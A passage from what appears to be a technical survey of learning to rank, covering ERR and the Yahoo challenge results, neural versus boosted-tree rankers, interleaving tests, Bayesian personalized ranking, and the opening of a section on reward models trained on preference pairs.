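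The product is the chance that the user is still reading. In the four-page example, R is 0.1875 for A and 0.0625 for B. The correct order has an ERR of 0.1875 + ½ × 0.0625 × 0.8125 = 0.213, and swapping A and B lowers it to 0.150.

DCG gives a page at a given rank the same credit whatever is above it, but ERR gives it less credit when the pages above it are relevant. A perfect page in second place adds 0.47 if the first page is useless and only 0.03 if the first page is also perfect. ERR isn't normalized, and most queries in the contest had no perfect page to put first, so a score of 0.47 doesn't mean that the ranking was half wrong.

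The table shows the test scores for track 1, with three baselines that Yahoo ran itself.

| Ranker | Method | ERR |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Word matching, similar to BM25 | 0.4285 |
| Baseline | Linear Ranking SVM | 0.4368 |
| Baseline | Boosted trees trained by regression | 0.4620 |
| 5th: Sorokina | Tree ensembles combining bagging and boosting | 0.4662 |
| 4th: Pavlov and Brunk | Tree ensembles combining bagging and boosting | 0.4668 |
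| 3rd: Parakhin | Not described; declined the prize | 0.4670 |
| 2nd: Gottschalk and Vogel | Random forests blended with boosted trees | 0.4679 |
| 1st: Burges and six colleagues | 12 models, mostly LambdaMART | 0.4686 |

The winning entry in the 2010 Yahoo challenge combined eight LambdaMART models, two LambdaRank networks and two logistic regressions. The team trained some of the LambdaMART and LambdaRank models to optimize ERR and the others to optimize NDCG. They tried several ways of weighting the 12 models, but adding the normalized scores worked just as well.

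Six of the ten pairwise differences among the top five entries were not statistically significant, including the winner's lead over second place (p = 0.26). The winner beat the regression baseline by 0.0066 in ERR, or 1.4%, while the baseline beat Ranking SVM by 0.0252, almost four times as much. The leading entries still made different mistakes. Choosing the best of the top ten entries for each query would have raised ERR to 0.497, although that choice requires knowing the grades.

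The top three scores in Track 2 were even closer, at 0.4635, 0.4632 and 0.4631. Gulin, Kuralenok and Pavlov (2011) point out in *Winning The Transfer Learning Track of Yahoo!'s Learning To Rank Challenge* that the winner, a pairwise method with boosted trees called YetiRank, used none of the American data. No team clearly beat the baseline of training on the local data alone.

### What the results imply about the loss

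In LETOR's baseline tests, linear regression did worse than the pairwise and listwise methods on most datasets. On the 150 homepage searches of HP2003, linear regression had an NDCG of 0.594 over the top ten results, compared with 0.807 for Ranking SVM. But in Yahoo's tests, regression with boosted trees easily beat Ranking SVM.

Chapelle and Chang attributed the contrast to the type of model. A linear function can't fit all the grades, so the loss determines which errors remain. A large ensemble of trees can fit the grades much more closely, so the choice of loss matters less. They also suspected that some of the gains in earlier papers were chance results on small datasets.

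Yahoo's regression baseline predicted R(g), the DCG gain divided by 16, which is a better target for DCG than the raw grade.

The contest didn't isolate the effect of the loss. Yahoo's regression baseline and Ranking SVM differ in both loss and model, and the winner's lead over regression reflects both its losses and the averaging of 12 models. The closest comparison is at the top of track 2, where a pairwise method and a classifier, both using boosted trees, were statistically tied (p = 0.71). For graded search data, then, switching from a linear function to trees seems to matter much more than switching from a pointwise loss to a pairwise one.

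### Neural networks against boosted trees

After the challenge, researchers kept proposing neural rankers, and many papers reported that these matched or beat LambdaMART. Qin and colleagues, at Google, found that some of the comparisons used RankLib, a weak implementation of LambdaMART. They repeated the comparisons with LightGBM, a stronger implementation. The table gives NDCG over the top ten results.

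| Ranker | WEB30K | Yahoo set 1 | Istella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Ranking SVM | 0.365 | 0.726 | 0.553 |
| LambdaMART (RankLib) | 0.465 | 0.746 | 0.659 |
| Best earlier neural ranker | 0.473 | 0.768 | 0.683 |
| LambdaMART (LightGBM) | 0.515 | 0.780 | 0.761 |
| Google's neural ranker | 0.529 | 0.777 | 0.753 |
| Average of 3 to 5 such rankers | 0.537 | 0.780 | 0.764 |

Google's ranker was a larger network that took logarithms of the features, because values such as click counts can be thousands of times larger for some pages than for others. Trees don't need this step because they only compare each feature with a threshold. The researchers also added random noise to the features during training to prevent overfitting, and let the network compare each page with the others on the list before scoring it.

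The averaged networks beat LambdaMART clearly on WEB30K, slightly on Istella and not at all on Yahoo, where the published features were already normalized. Qin and colleagues considered averaging fair because LambdaMART is itself an ensemble of trees. But the Yahoo winners had improved their results by combining several LambdaMART models, and the networks were compared with only one.

They also trained one standard network with different losses, which isolates the effect of the loss better than the Yahoo contest did.

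| Loss | WEB30K | Istella |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise logistic | 0.485 | 0.695 |
| RankNet | 0.490 | 0.718 |
| LambdaRank | 0.489 | 0.709 |
| Listwise softmax | 0.504 | 0.725 |

LambdaRank did slightly worse than RankNet here, unlike in Microsoft's original tests. The best and worst of these losses differed by 0.019 NDCG on WEB30K and 0.030 on Istella. With the softmax loss, taking logarithms of the features raised NDCG by 0.031 and 0.024 respectively, so the choice of loss mattered about as much as scaling the inputs. The two LambdaMART programs implement the same method, but their scores differed by far more, 0.050 and 0.102.

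Neural networks had some further wins in later work. *Born Again Neural Rankers* trained new networks to reproduce the scores of earlier ones, and the new networks beat boosted trees on seven of nine measures. *Pretrained deep models outperform GBDTs in Learning-To-Rank under label scarcity* reports that when grades are scarce, networks can beat boosted trees by first learning from ungraded data. It also cites research on tabular data in general, where networks at best matched boosted trees.

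Neither approach has displaced the other for numerical features. *Industry Insights from Comparing Deep Learning and GBDT Models for E-Commerce Learning-to-Rank* (2025) compared the two again for online shops. *DenoiseRank* (2026) proposed a new neural ranker, and *Metric-agnostic Learning-to-Rank via Boosting and Rank Approximation* (2026) proposed a new method based on boosting.

Neural networks have a clearer advantage when they can read text, which these datasets don't include. *The Istella22 Dataset* (Dato, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2022) provides 2,198 test queries with both text and 220 features. Rankers that read the text did worse than those that used the features, but the text rankers' scores gave the feature-based rankers a strong signal when added as features. The comparison favoured the feature-based rankers because the training queries had no text, so only these rankers could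 learn from Istella's own grades.

### What these datasets leave out

Yahoo hid its queries, pages and feature names to keep competitors from copying its ranking methods, so a researcher who finds a badly ranked page can't look at it to see what went wrong, or design a feature to fix the problem. Microsoft names the features in MSLR but identifies queries and pages only by number.

The candidate pages are fixed too, so a test on Yahoo's data measures how well a ranker orders about 24 pages that other search engines had already placed near the top. It can't show whether the ranker would reject the far worse pages in a full index, or whether the candidates left out a better page.

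Researchers still rely on these old collections. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026) uses WEB30K and the small version of Istella, and *From Noise to Order* (2026) also uses queries that TREC collected in 2007. The web and what people search for have changed since then. Reusing the same test queries for so long also makes it more likely that some published gains reflect quirks of those queries.

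Some features depend on earlier rankings. Both Yahoo and Microsoft included click data, which reflects position bias because users tend to click pages that are ranked higher. A new ranker can therefore score well partly by learning where the old search engine put each page. A newly published page has no clicks, so it may rank lower than it should.

Finally, each grade records an editor's opinion of one page on its own. Two copies of a perfect page both get a 4, and NDCG rewards a ranker for showing them together, although the second is useless to the reader. ERR reduces the credit for the second copy, but it would reduce it just as much for a different perfect page that the reader might want. Using either measure also assumes that editors and users want the same pages. In the Baidu results, better click predictions did not bring better agreement with experts, which gives reason to doubt that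 assumption.

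## Testing on live users: interleaving

A search engine can also test a new ranker on its users. The usual method is an A/B test, which randomly assigns some users to the old ranker and others to the new one, then compares a measure such as clicks or purchases per search. The two groups contain different people with different searches, which can hide a small difference between the rankers. *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* (Bi, Castells and colleagues, 2022) states that A/B tests of search rankers typically take several weeks to reach a significant result.

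Interleaving mixes both rankers' results into one list and credits each click to the ranker that supplied the clicked result. The rankers are therefore compared on the same user and query. Wikimedia Research has used the method to evaluate changes to its search engine and describes each user as their own baseline.

Interleaving also lets users choose between the rankers' results. Suppose 100 people run the same search, and each clicks the best result they can find. In an A/B test, every search gets one click under either ranker, so the number of clicks doesn't show which ranker is better. But if both rankers' best results appear in one list and 60 people click the new ranker's, the clicks show that most people preferred it.

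### Building the list and crediting clicks

Joachims used the first version, balanced interleaving, to test Striver. It works as follows:

1. Toss a coin to decide which ranker goes first.
2. Let the rankers take turns offering their next result, from the top down. If that result is already in the list, the ranker misses its turn.
3. Stop when one ranker runs out of results.
4. Find the lowest result that the user clicked, and let k be the better of its ranks in the two original rankings. Count the clicked results in each ranker's own top k.

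Team-draft interleaving, which Filip Radlinski, Madhu Kurup and Thorsten Joachims introduced in 2008, copies the way two captains pick teams for a friendly game:

1. Toss a coin to decide which ranker picks first in this round.
2. Let each ranker add its highest result that isn't already in the list. That result joins the ranker's team.
3. Repeat with a new coin toss until one ranker runs out of results.
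4. Credit each clicked result to the ranker whose team it is on.

Suppose the old ranker returns pages K, L, M, N and the new one returns L, X, K, Y. If the old ranker goes first, balanced interleaving shows K, L, X, M, N. Team-draft produces the same list if the old ranker picks first in rounds one and three and the new ranker picks first in round two.

| Position | Page | Old ranker's rank | New ranker's rank | Team |
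|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K | 1 | 3 | old |
| 2 | L | 2 | 1 | new |
| 3 | X | – | 2 | new |
| 4 | M | 3 | – | old |
| 5 | N | 4 | – | old |

The user clicks L and X. Under balanced interleaving, X is the lowest clicked page and the better of its two ranks is 2, so k is 2. The old ranker's top two contain one clicked page (L) and the new ranker's contain both, so the new ranker wins 2–1. Team-draft credits both clicks to the new ranker, which wins 2–0. Either way, this search counts as one vote for the new ranker, and the test adds up the votes from many searches.

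### When random clicks produce a winner

Balanced interleaving can favour one ranker even when clicks carry no information. Suppose the old ranker returns K, L, M, N, the new one returns L, M, N, K, and each user clicks one page at random. The click counts for the ranker that placed the page higher. The new ranker placed L, M and N higher, so it wins 75% of the searches.

Team-draft interleaving removes this bias. K always joins the old ranker's team and L the new ranker's, and a coin toss decides which team gets M and which gets N. Each team has two pages, so random clicks favour neither ranker.

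However, team-draft can miss a difference between the same two lists. If M is the only useful page, the new ranker is better because it puts M second instead of third. But M is assigned to each team half the time, so the result is a tie.

Probabilistic interleaving, which Katja Hofmann, Shimon Whiteson and Maarten de Rijke proposed in 2011, can detect this difference. On its turn, a ranker may pick any remaining page, but it is less likely to pick one it ranks lower. The method then divides the credit for a click according to how likely each ranker was to have supplied the page. Suppose the chance of picking a page is proportional to 1/rank³, and M comes first in the mixed list. The old ranker ranks M third, so it picks M with a chance proportional to 1/27. The new one ranks M second, so its chance is proportional to 1/8, and it gets 77% of the credit for a click on M.

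The random picks can put a poor result near the top, which makes the search worse for users in the test. Calculating exact credit also requires summing over every sequence of picks that could have produced the list. The number of sequences grows exponentially with the list's length, so researchers usually estimate the credit from a random sample.

### Rankers made worse on purpose

Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims wanted to check whether clicks could identify the better of two rankers. They deliberately made the arXiv search engine's ranking worse, for example by swapping some of the top results with lower ones, so that they already knew which ranker was better. They then tested eight absolute measures of user behaviour, including the number of clicks, how often users reworded their query and how often they left without clicking.

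None of the eight absolute measures reliably reflected the quality of the rankings, although the differences in quality were large. Balanced and team-draft interleaving both consistently identified the better rankings. The absolute measures might have worked with more data, but collecting it would have taken much longer on a site with arXiv's traffic.

### Agreement with expert grades

The arXiv collection had no expert grades, so the study couldn't show whether interleaving agreed with measures such as NDCG. Radlinski and Craswell (2010), in *Comparing the Sensitivity of Information Retrieval Metrics*, tested this on five pairs of rankers from the normal development of Bing. Three pairs differed by major revisions and two by small changes. Trained judges had graded the top ten results for about 12,000 queries. Team-draft interleaving ran on a small share of Bing's users until each pair had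 about 200,000 searches with clicks.

In the table, NDCG covers the top five results and runs from 0 to 100. The interleaving lead is the share of votes for the ranker that the developers expected to win, minus 50 percentage points. The last two columns leave out clicks on results at the top of the page that both rankers put in the same order, because a coin toss decides which ranker gets credit for them.

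| Rankers compared | NDCG gain | Interleaving lead | Searches affected | Lead in affected searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C (major) | 1.41 | 1.4 | 40.3% | 3.5 |
| B and C (major) | 0.83 | 1.2 | 36.8% | 3.2 |
| A and B (major) | 0.58 | 0.9 | 38.5% | 2.1 |
| Change to rare queries | 0.20 | 0.6 | 7.1% | 6.9 |
| Small change to settings | 0.01 | −0.4 | 28.6% | −1.1 |

The two methods agreed on the winner in the first four comparisons, and larger gains in NDCG came with larger interleaving leads. The correlation was 0.88, based on only five points. In the fifth comparison, users significantly preferred the ranker that the developers had expected to lose, although the two rankers' NDCG scores were almost the same. This result doesn't establish which method was right.

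Individual searches can show why a ranker won. One query, about the actor Shaun Cassidy and the television series *Ruby & the Rockits*, produced a winner in 27 searches. In 19 of them, the deciding click was on Cassidy's Wikipedia page, which ranker C ranked higher than ranker A did.

Radlinski and Craswell also drew random samples of different sizes to see how much data each method needed. Interleaving gave the same winner in about 95% of samples of 50,000 searches. For the major revisions, grades were about as reliable with 5,000 judged queries, or up to 50,000 grades per ranker. The small changes needed more than 10,000 queries. With 50 to 200 queries, as in many research test collections, the better ranker had the higher NDCG in only 50% to 90% of samples. Unlike grades, the clicks from an interleaving test can't be reused to compare other rankers.

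Position bias adds noise to these votes. Users may click the top result out of habit, so Radlinski and Craswell tried giving more weight to clicks further down, in proportion to the logarithm of the position. With 10,000 searches, this raised the share of samples in which the overall winner came out ahead from 91.3% to 93.5%.

In 2012, Olivier Chapelle, Joachims, Radlinski and Yisong Yue combined evidence from Bing and arXiv with tests at Yahoo and again found that interleaving generally agreed with expert judgments. *Interleaved Online Testing in Large-Scale Systems* (Bi, Li and colleagues, 2023) cites that study among those showing that interleaving needs 10 to 100 times less traffic than an A/B test.

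### Amazon's correction

Chapelle and his co-authors expected cases like the shifted lists to be rare, or to favour each ranker about equally often. At Amazon, they were common and favoured the old ranker. When a new ranker moves one product up the page, each product it passes drops one place, so balanced interleaving gives the old ranker more chances to win clicks.

Team-draft interleaving would have removed the bias, but Amazon answers almost a third of its search traffic from stored results, and team-draft needs many more stored lists per query than balanced interleaving. Balanced interleaving needs only two, one for each result of the coin toss. Probabilistic interleaving can produce any order of the results.

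Bi and colleagues therefore kept the balanced lists and changed the credit. A click counts only for the ranker that placed the product higher, or for neither if the ranks are equal. They then divide each ranker's credit by its share of the results that could have earned credit:

corrected credit = credit from clicks / (results credited to this ranker / results credited to either ranker).

The counts include only results that the user saw. In the K, L, M, N example, the new ranker holds three of the four results and the old ranker one. If users click each page with probability p, the corrected credits are 3p / (3/4) = 4p and p / (1/4) = 4p, so the rankers tie. If users click only M, the new ranker gets all the credit and wins. The correction uses the same idea as inverse-propensity weighting for clicks, and in this example it avoids both the false winner and team-draft's false tie.

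The correction can still produce the wrong winner. Suppose one ranker returns x, a, b, y and the other returns c, y, a, b, and users want only x and y. The first ranker is better because it returns both, with x at the top. But it also returns a and b, which nobody clicks, so the correction divides its one click by 3/5 and the other ranker's one click by 2/5. The second ranker wins by 2.5 to 1.67. Bi and colleagues expected such cases to be too rare to affect a large experiment.

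They tested the method on ten pairs of rankers that Amazon had already compared in A/B tests, with 2.6 million to 54.2 million sessions per experiment. They measured revenue instead of clicks. Without the correction, balanced interleaving disagreed with the A/B test about the winner in three experiments, the three with the most uneven chances of credit. With the correction, it agreed in all ten, and the correlation between the effects measured by interleaving and by A/B testing rose from 0.53 to 0.89.

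On average, the corrected method needed about one-sixtieth as much data as the A/B tests to reach significant results. Ten experiments give only a rough estimate of how often it will agree with A/B tests, and the researchers compared it with team-draft and probabilistic interleaving only in simulations. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (2025) reports a similar gain at Airbnb, where interleaving was about 50 times faster than A/B testing and the two methods agreed on the direction of the effect in 82% of 29 comparisons.

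### Ordering several rankers

Developers often have more than two rankers to compare. If the results are transitive, they can put the rankers in order without comparing every pair, as with assessors' preferences. Bi and colleagues tested for transitivity in 2023 by interleaving all 45 pairs of ten Amazon rankers. They drew an arrow from the winner to the loser of each pair with a significant difference, then looked for loops, which would violate transitivity.

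They found none. One ranker came first, followed by a group of five that they couldn't separate, then a single ranker, a group of two and another single ranker. They estimated that A/B tests would have taken more than three times as long and needed 2.5 times the traffic.

The test could detect only strong violations, because each of the 45 comparisons had to meet a strict significance threshold before it counted. Transitivity is also weaker than what the Bradley–Terry model requires, because it concerns only which ranker wins, not by how much.

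### How much better is the winner?

An interleaving result doesn't translate directly into business terms. If users prefer the new ranker in 51% of searches, a shop still doesn't know how much switching everyone to it would raise sales, or whether the gain would cover the cost of the launch.

To estimate this, Bi and colleagues used 75 pairs of rankers that Amazon had tested both ways. They fitted a straight line through zero,

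A/B effect = β × interleaving effect,

giving more weight to the more precise measurements. For one new ranker, the line predicted a change of −0.32% in a user measure, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.43% to −0.21%. The A/B test measured −0.15%, with an interval from −0.42% to 0.12%. Interleaving had used only 1.15% as many samples.

The intervals overlap, but this is weak evidence because the A/B result is also consistent with no change. The 75 pairs are better evidence, because interleaving and A/B tests disagreed about the winner only about as often as random measurement error would predict. β comes from one shop's past experiments, so another company would need to run its own A/B tests before making such predictions.

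### What interleaving misses

Some rankers choose results that work well together, such as homes at a range of prices. Mixing two lists breaks up these sets. In one such case at Airbnb, interleaving showed a significant loss for a new ranker, but the A/B test showed no change in bookings. Mixing can also spoil the layout of a page that groups news stories or images.

Interleaving also cannot measure slow effects. A better ranker might lead people to use the search engine more often over several months. But everyone in an interleaving test sees results from both rankers, so there are no separate groups whose later visits can be compared. An A/B test can measure this effect if it runs for long enough.

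Users also click on results because they look good on the results page. A ranker that favours pages with exaggerated titles may therefore win an interleaving test even though users are disappointed when they open those pages. Crediting purchases instead of clicks, as Amazon does, reduces this problem for shops, but a search engine for information has no equally clear sign that the user found what they wanted.

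### Blind voting on chatbots

Websites such as Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, compare language models in a similar way. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side and votes for the better one. As in interleaving, the same person judges both systems on the same request and gives a preference instead of a grade. The site fits Bradley–Terry strengths to the votes to produce a leaderboard.

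The main difference is that interleaving uses people's behavior during ordinary searches, while these sites collect explicit votes. Radlinski and Craswell objected that showing two search rankings side by side requires a special interface and so takes users out of their natural setting. Visitors to a voting site may likewise ask questions just to test the models, and may not need the answers.

A vote also covers a whole answer, so unlike the clicks on Shaun Cassidy's Wikipedia page, it can't show which part decided the choice. A voter may choose a confident, well-formatted answer without checking whether it is correct, just as a searcher may click an attractive title. An online shop can check interleaving results against later purchases, but a vote alone gives no evidence of whether the answer proved useful.

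## Ranking items for each user: Bayesian personalized ranking

The log of an online shop or video service records what each user bought or watched but not what they rejected, unlike a vote on a chatbot site, where the visitor sees two answers and rejects one. The rest of the catalogue is a mixture of items the user doesn't want and items they would like but haven't found. A recommender has to rank that mixture separately for each user.

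A simple approach labels every purchase 1 and every other item 0, then trains a model to predict the labels. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012; first presented in 2009) pointed out in *BPR* that this gives a 0 to the very items the system will have to rank later. A model that fitted the labels perfectly would give all these items the same score. Their alternative, Bayesian personalized ranking (BPR), trains on pairs of items.

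### Seen beats unseen

BPR assumes that a user prefers every item they have bought, watched or clicked to every item they haven't. These are usually called "seen" and "unseen" items, although the user may have come across an unseen item and ignored it.

Suppose a service has five films and a user has watched two. BPR assumes the user prefers each watched film to each unwatched one, which gives 2 × 3 = 6 preference pairs. These pairs don't order the two watched films or the three unwatched ones. The recommender has to rank the unwatched films, so it must learn their order from other users' data. If the scores for each user and film were learned independently, BPR would push the three unwatched films down equally and learn no more than the model that predicts labels.

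### Deriving the criterion

Rendle and colleagues looked for the model parameters that are most probable given the preferences. By Bayes' rule,

p(parameters | preferences) is proportional to p(preferences | parameters) × p(parameters).

BPR treats users as independent of one another, and each user's preference on one pair as independent of their preferences on all other pairs. The likelihood is then a product over triples of a user u, a seen item i and an unseen item j. Each term is P, the probability that u prefers i to j, which BPR calculates by applying RankNet's formula to the difference between the two items' scores.

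For the second factor, they gave each parameter a normal distribution with a mean of zero. The logarithm of a normal density with variance v is −θ²/(2v) plus a constant, so taking logarithms of the whole product gives

BPR criterion = (the sum of log P over all triples) − λ × (the sum of the squared parameters), with λ = 1/(2v).

Maximizing this criterion means minimizing the pairwise logistic loss plus a penalty on large parameters. Ranking SVM has the same kind of penalty.

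The assumption that pairs are independent is unrealistic. One purchase from a catalogue of 4,000 items produces almost 4,000 pairs, and the formula treats each as separate evidence. Developers choose λ by testing on held-out data, which can partly correct for this overcounting. The Bayesian argument therefore explains the form of the criterion better than it justifies any particular value of λ.

The criterion is also close to AUC, which for one user is the share of seen–unseen pairs ranked in the right order. BPR replaces the count of correct pairs with the smooth function log P. It also sums over triples instead of averaging over users, so users with more purchases have more influence, as queries with more pairs do in Ranking SVM.

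### One update with matrix factorization

BPR works with any model that scores a user and an item. Rendle and colleagues mainly used matrix factorization, which gives each user a short vector w and each item a vector h of the same length. The score is their dot product. Nobody supplies features, because training learns both sets of vectors from the log. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a triple at random.
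2. Calculate the score difference d and the push, 1 / (1 + exp(d)).
3. Change w by α × (push × (h(i) − h(j)) − λw), where α is the learning rate.
4. Change h(i) by α × (push × w − λh(i)) and h(j) by α × (−push × w − λh(j)), using the old w.

The paper's printed update adds the penalty term instead of subtracting it, which contradicts its own criterion.

In this example, α is 0.1 and λ is 0.01. The unseen film starts with the higher score, so d is −0.3 and the push is 0.574.

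| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| User's vector | (1, 0.5) | (0.976, 0.511) |
| Seen film's vector | (0.2, 0.4) | (0.257, 0.428) |
| Unseen film's vector | (0.6, 0.2) | (0.542, 0.171) |
| Seen film's score | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Unseen film's score | 0.70 | 0.62 |

One step halves the gap. It also changes both films' scores for everyone else, which is how one person's choices affect another's recommendations.

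Drawing triples at random makes training converge much faster than going through the data user by user, which produces long runs of updates with the same user and seen item. Random drawing also lets the developer stop long before using every triple. Rendle and colleagues found that a number of steps proportional to the number of recorded purchases was usually enough.

### The original experiments

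Rendle and colleagues tested BPR on purchases from Rossmann's online shop and on a sample of Netflix ratings.

| Dataset | Users | Items | Recorded actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rossmann | 10,000 | 4,000 | 426,612 |
| Netflix sample | 10,000 | 5,000 | 565,738 |

The researchers hid one action per user, trained on the rest, and measured how often the hidden item scored higher than an item the user had never chosen (the AUC). They repeated this ten times with different hidden items. BPR had the highest AUC on both datasets, whether it trained matrix factorization or a nearest-neighbour model. On Netflix, BPR with vectors of 8 numbers roughly matched weighted matrix factorization with vectors of 128. Weighted matrix factorization fits the 0 and 1 labels by squared error and gives more weight to the 1s. Both methods use the same scoring function, so the comparison is good evidence that the training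 method mattered.

However, AUC is almost exactly what BPR trains for, and it is a poor measure of quality at the top of the list. Rendle and colleagues calculated that no single ranking shown to every Netflix user could exceed an AUC of 0.88. Even a score of 0.88 puts the hidden film around 600th on average, far below what a user would see.

The Netflix test also shows how rough the assumption about seen items can be. The researchers removed the star ratings, so a film a user had given one star counted as preferred to every film they hadn't rated.

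### Unseen items the user never had a chance to choose

A user can't buy a product that the shop never showed them. Ren, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Unbiased Pairwise Learning from Implicit Feedback for Recommender Systems*, treat a click as the product of two events. The system shows the item, with probability θ, and the user finds it relevant, with probability γ. An item without a click is then irrelevant with probability

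(1 − γ) / (1 − θγ).

Suppose two items each have a 50% chance of being relevant, and the system shows one to 90% of users and the other to 10%. If a user clicks neither, the first is irrelevant with probability 0.91 and the second with probability 0.53. BPR treats both missing clicks as equally certain rejections.

Their method, UPL, multiplies each triple's loss by this probability for the unseen item and divides it by θ for the seen one. Researchers use the same division, called inverse-propensity weighting, for search clicks. Saito's earlier correction, in *Unbiased Pairwise Learning from Biased Implicit Feedback*, also uses pairs of two clicked items. If θ is 0.1 for both items, such a pair gets a weight of −90, while UPL's weights could be at most 10 at that θ. Large negative weights make training unstable, so developers have to clip them.

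Ren and colleagues compared the methods on two sets of ratings, Yahoo! R3 and Coat, whose test items were selected at random. They simulated clicks from the star ratings in the training data. The table gives DCG over the top five items.

| Method | Yahoo! R3 | Yahoo! R3, rare items | Coat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted matrix factorization | 0.096 | 0.053 | 0.124 |
| BPR | 0.104 | 0.057 | 0.121 |
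| Saito's correction | 0.107 | 0.062 | 0.127 |
| UPL | 0.110 | 0.063 | 0.129 |

They also replaced a BPR model with UPL in a content recommender at Tencent. The BPR model had supplied about 30% of the items on display. In a seven-day A/B test, time spent in the app rose by 0.7% per person. The most-shown items lost 2.4% of their impressions, and rarely shown items gained 1.3%.

The correction depends on knowing θ, which the offline tests estimated from each item's click count. This estimate can't distinguish an item that many people like from one that the system shows to many people.

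### Popular items

The same confusion explains why BPR favours popular items. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2022) proved in *Cross Pairwise Ranking for Unbiased Item Recommendation* that BPR's scores reflect relevance multiplied by exposure. For example, a user might have a 30% chance of liking film A and a 60% chance of liking film B, but an 80% chance of being shown A and a 20% chance of being shown B. The chances of a recorded view are then 24% for A and 12% for B, so BPR learns to rank A first. The service then shows A more often, which produces more views of A for the next round of training.

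Wan and colleagues proposed a loss that uses two users at a time, each of whom has chosen an item the other hasn't. It applies the logistic loss to

½ × (s(1,1) + s(2,2) − s(1,2) − s(2,1)),

where s(1,2) is the first user's score for the second user's item. Each item appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so any bonus an item gets from its popularity cancels.

Because of this cancellation, however, adding 100 to every user's score for one film leaves the loss unchanged, even though it puts the film first for everyone. The proof that the loss is unbiased shows that the true scores satisfy its conditions, but not that training will find them. In practice, short vectors and the penalty on large parameters discourage such shifts, and Wan and colleagues report better results with this loss than with other corrections on two datasets.

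### Easy pairs

Most items in a large catalogue don't interest a given user, and a model soon learns to score them well below the items the user chose. At a score difference of 5, the gradient is multiplied by only 0.007, so a randomly drawn triple usually barely changes the model. Rendle (2021), in *Item Recommendation from Implicit Feedback*, identifies this as one of BPR's two main problems. The other is that AUC gives no extra weight to the top of the list.

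Drawing high-ranked unseen items more often helps with both. LambdaRank's weights would also emphasize the top, but they require the positions of both items in the full catalogue, which is expensive to calculate for every triple. Rendle describes two cheaper methods:

- WARP draws unseen items until one scores above the seen item or within a margin of 1 below it. If this takes only a few draws, many items must rank above the seen one, so the triple gets a large weight.
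- Adaptive sampling picks one position in the user's vector, favouring positions that affect the scores most. It then draws an item from near the top of a stored list sorted by that position.

The harder pairs these methods choose are more often wrong, because the unseen items with the highest scores are also the ones the user is most likely to want. Zeno Gantner, a co-author of the BPR paper, and colleagues instead assumed that a user who hasn't chosen a popular item is more likely to have really rejected it, according to *Adapting Triplet Importance of Implicit Feedback for Personalized Recommendation* (2022). Researchers are still looking for a better rule, and *Towards Reliable Negative Sampling for Recommendation with Implicit Feedback via In-Community Popularity* (2026) bases the choice on popularity within a community of users.

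### Testing BPR again

Many papers use BPR as a baseline and report beating it. In *Revisiting BPR*, Milogradskii, Lashinin and colleagues (2024) tested whether these results were partly due to how BPR was implemented. They compared several open-source implementations with their own, which included adaptive sampling, on about 9.7 million film ratings from MovieLens and 32.5 million records from the Million Song Dataset. The table gives NDCG over the top 100 items.

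| Method | MovieLens | Million Song |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular items | 0.191 | 0.058 |
| BPR in RecBole | 0.179 | 0.012 |
| BPR in LightFM | 0.184 | 0.058 |
| BPR in Implicit | 0.288 | 0.257 |
| BPR in Cornac | 0.369 | 0.311 |
| BPR, their version | 0.401 | 0.329 |
| Mult-VAE, a neural network | 0.416 | 0.297 |
| EASE, a linear model | 0.422 | 0.391 |

Two of the libraries did no better than recommending the same popular items to everyone. A paper that used either as its baseline would have beaten BPR easily without showing much about its own method.

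Adaptive sampling raised NDCG from 0.388 to 0.401 on MovieLens and cut training from 350 passes through the data to 85. Separate values of the penalty λ for users, seen items and unseen items worked best on MovieLens, but a single shared value worked better on the song dataset.

Milogradskii and colleagues suspected that RecBole and LightFM did badly because their optimizers adapt the size of each step. RecBole uses Adam, which keeps a running average of past gradients. Easy pairs keep that average small, so a rare hard pair has less effect. But their own version reached 0.382 on MovieLens with Adam and random sampling, so the optimizer alone can't explain RecBole's 0.179.

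They also trained on older data and tested on newer data, which is closer to how a recommender works. In this test, BPR did significantly better than every other method on Yelp reviews, with an NDCG of 0.061 against 0.053 for EASE. On MovieLens, its small lead over EASE and Mult-VAE was not significant. The researchers tuned more settings for BPR than for the other two methods, which may have helped it.

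### BPR and softmax losses

Many newer recommenders use a softmax loss, which compares the seen item with many unseen ones at once. *SimCE* (2024) says BPR trains slowly partly because it uses only one unseen item per step.

The softmax also concentrates on the hardest items. Suppose one unseen item scores 2 above the seen item and 100 others score 3 below it. BPR gives the hard item a push of 0.88 and the easy ones a combined push of 4.74, while the softmax gives them 0.55 and 0.37.

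A catalogue may have millions of items, so developers usually calculate the softmax over a sample and correct for each item's chance of being drawn. Rendle shows that with one sampled item, the loss becomes the pairwise logistic loss with a shifted score difference. If that item is drawn uniformly from 4,000, the shift is log 4,000, or 8.3. The seen item must then score 8.3 higher than the sampled item to get the loss that BPR gives to a tie, because the sampled item represents the whole catalogue.

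*NDCG-Consistent Softmax Approximation with Accelerated Convergence* (2025) compares the losses by NDCG over the top ten.

| Method | MovieLens | Electronics | Steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPR | 0.212 | 0.0154 | 0.0521 |
| Sampled softmax | 0.238 | 0.0152 | 0.0549 |
| Weighted matrix factorization | 0.280 | 0.0178 | 0.0544 |

Sampled softmax beat BPR on two of the three datasets and practically tied with it on the third. Weighted matrix factorization beat BPR on all three, although BPR had beaten it on AUC in 2009. The change of measure may explain part of this reversal, but the replicability study shows that tuning and software can also change BPR's score by this much.

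BPR remains common despite these results. *On the Impact of Graph Neural Networks in Recommender Systems* (2025) covers recommenders that learn from the network of links between users and items, and reports that many of them still train with the BPR loss, often with extra terms.

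## Training a language-model reward model on preference pairs

A reward model learns an order of responses for each prompt, much as Bayesian personalized ranking learns an order of items for each user. It gives each response a number, the reward, which developers use to pick the best of several responses or to train a language model to write better ones. Researchers at OpenAI, at first with colleagues at DeepMind, developed the standard procedure for training reward models between 2017 and 2022.

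### From pages to responses

The main parts of a web ranker all have counterparts in a reward model.

| Web search | Reward model |
|---|---|
| Query | Prompt |
| Candidate page | Response, usually written by a language model |
| Assessor | Annotator, who may be a person or another model |
| Features computed in advance | The text of the prompt and the response |
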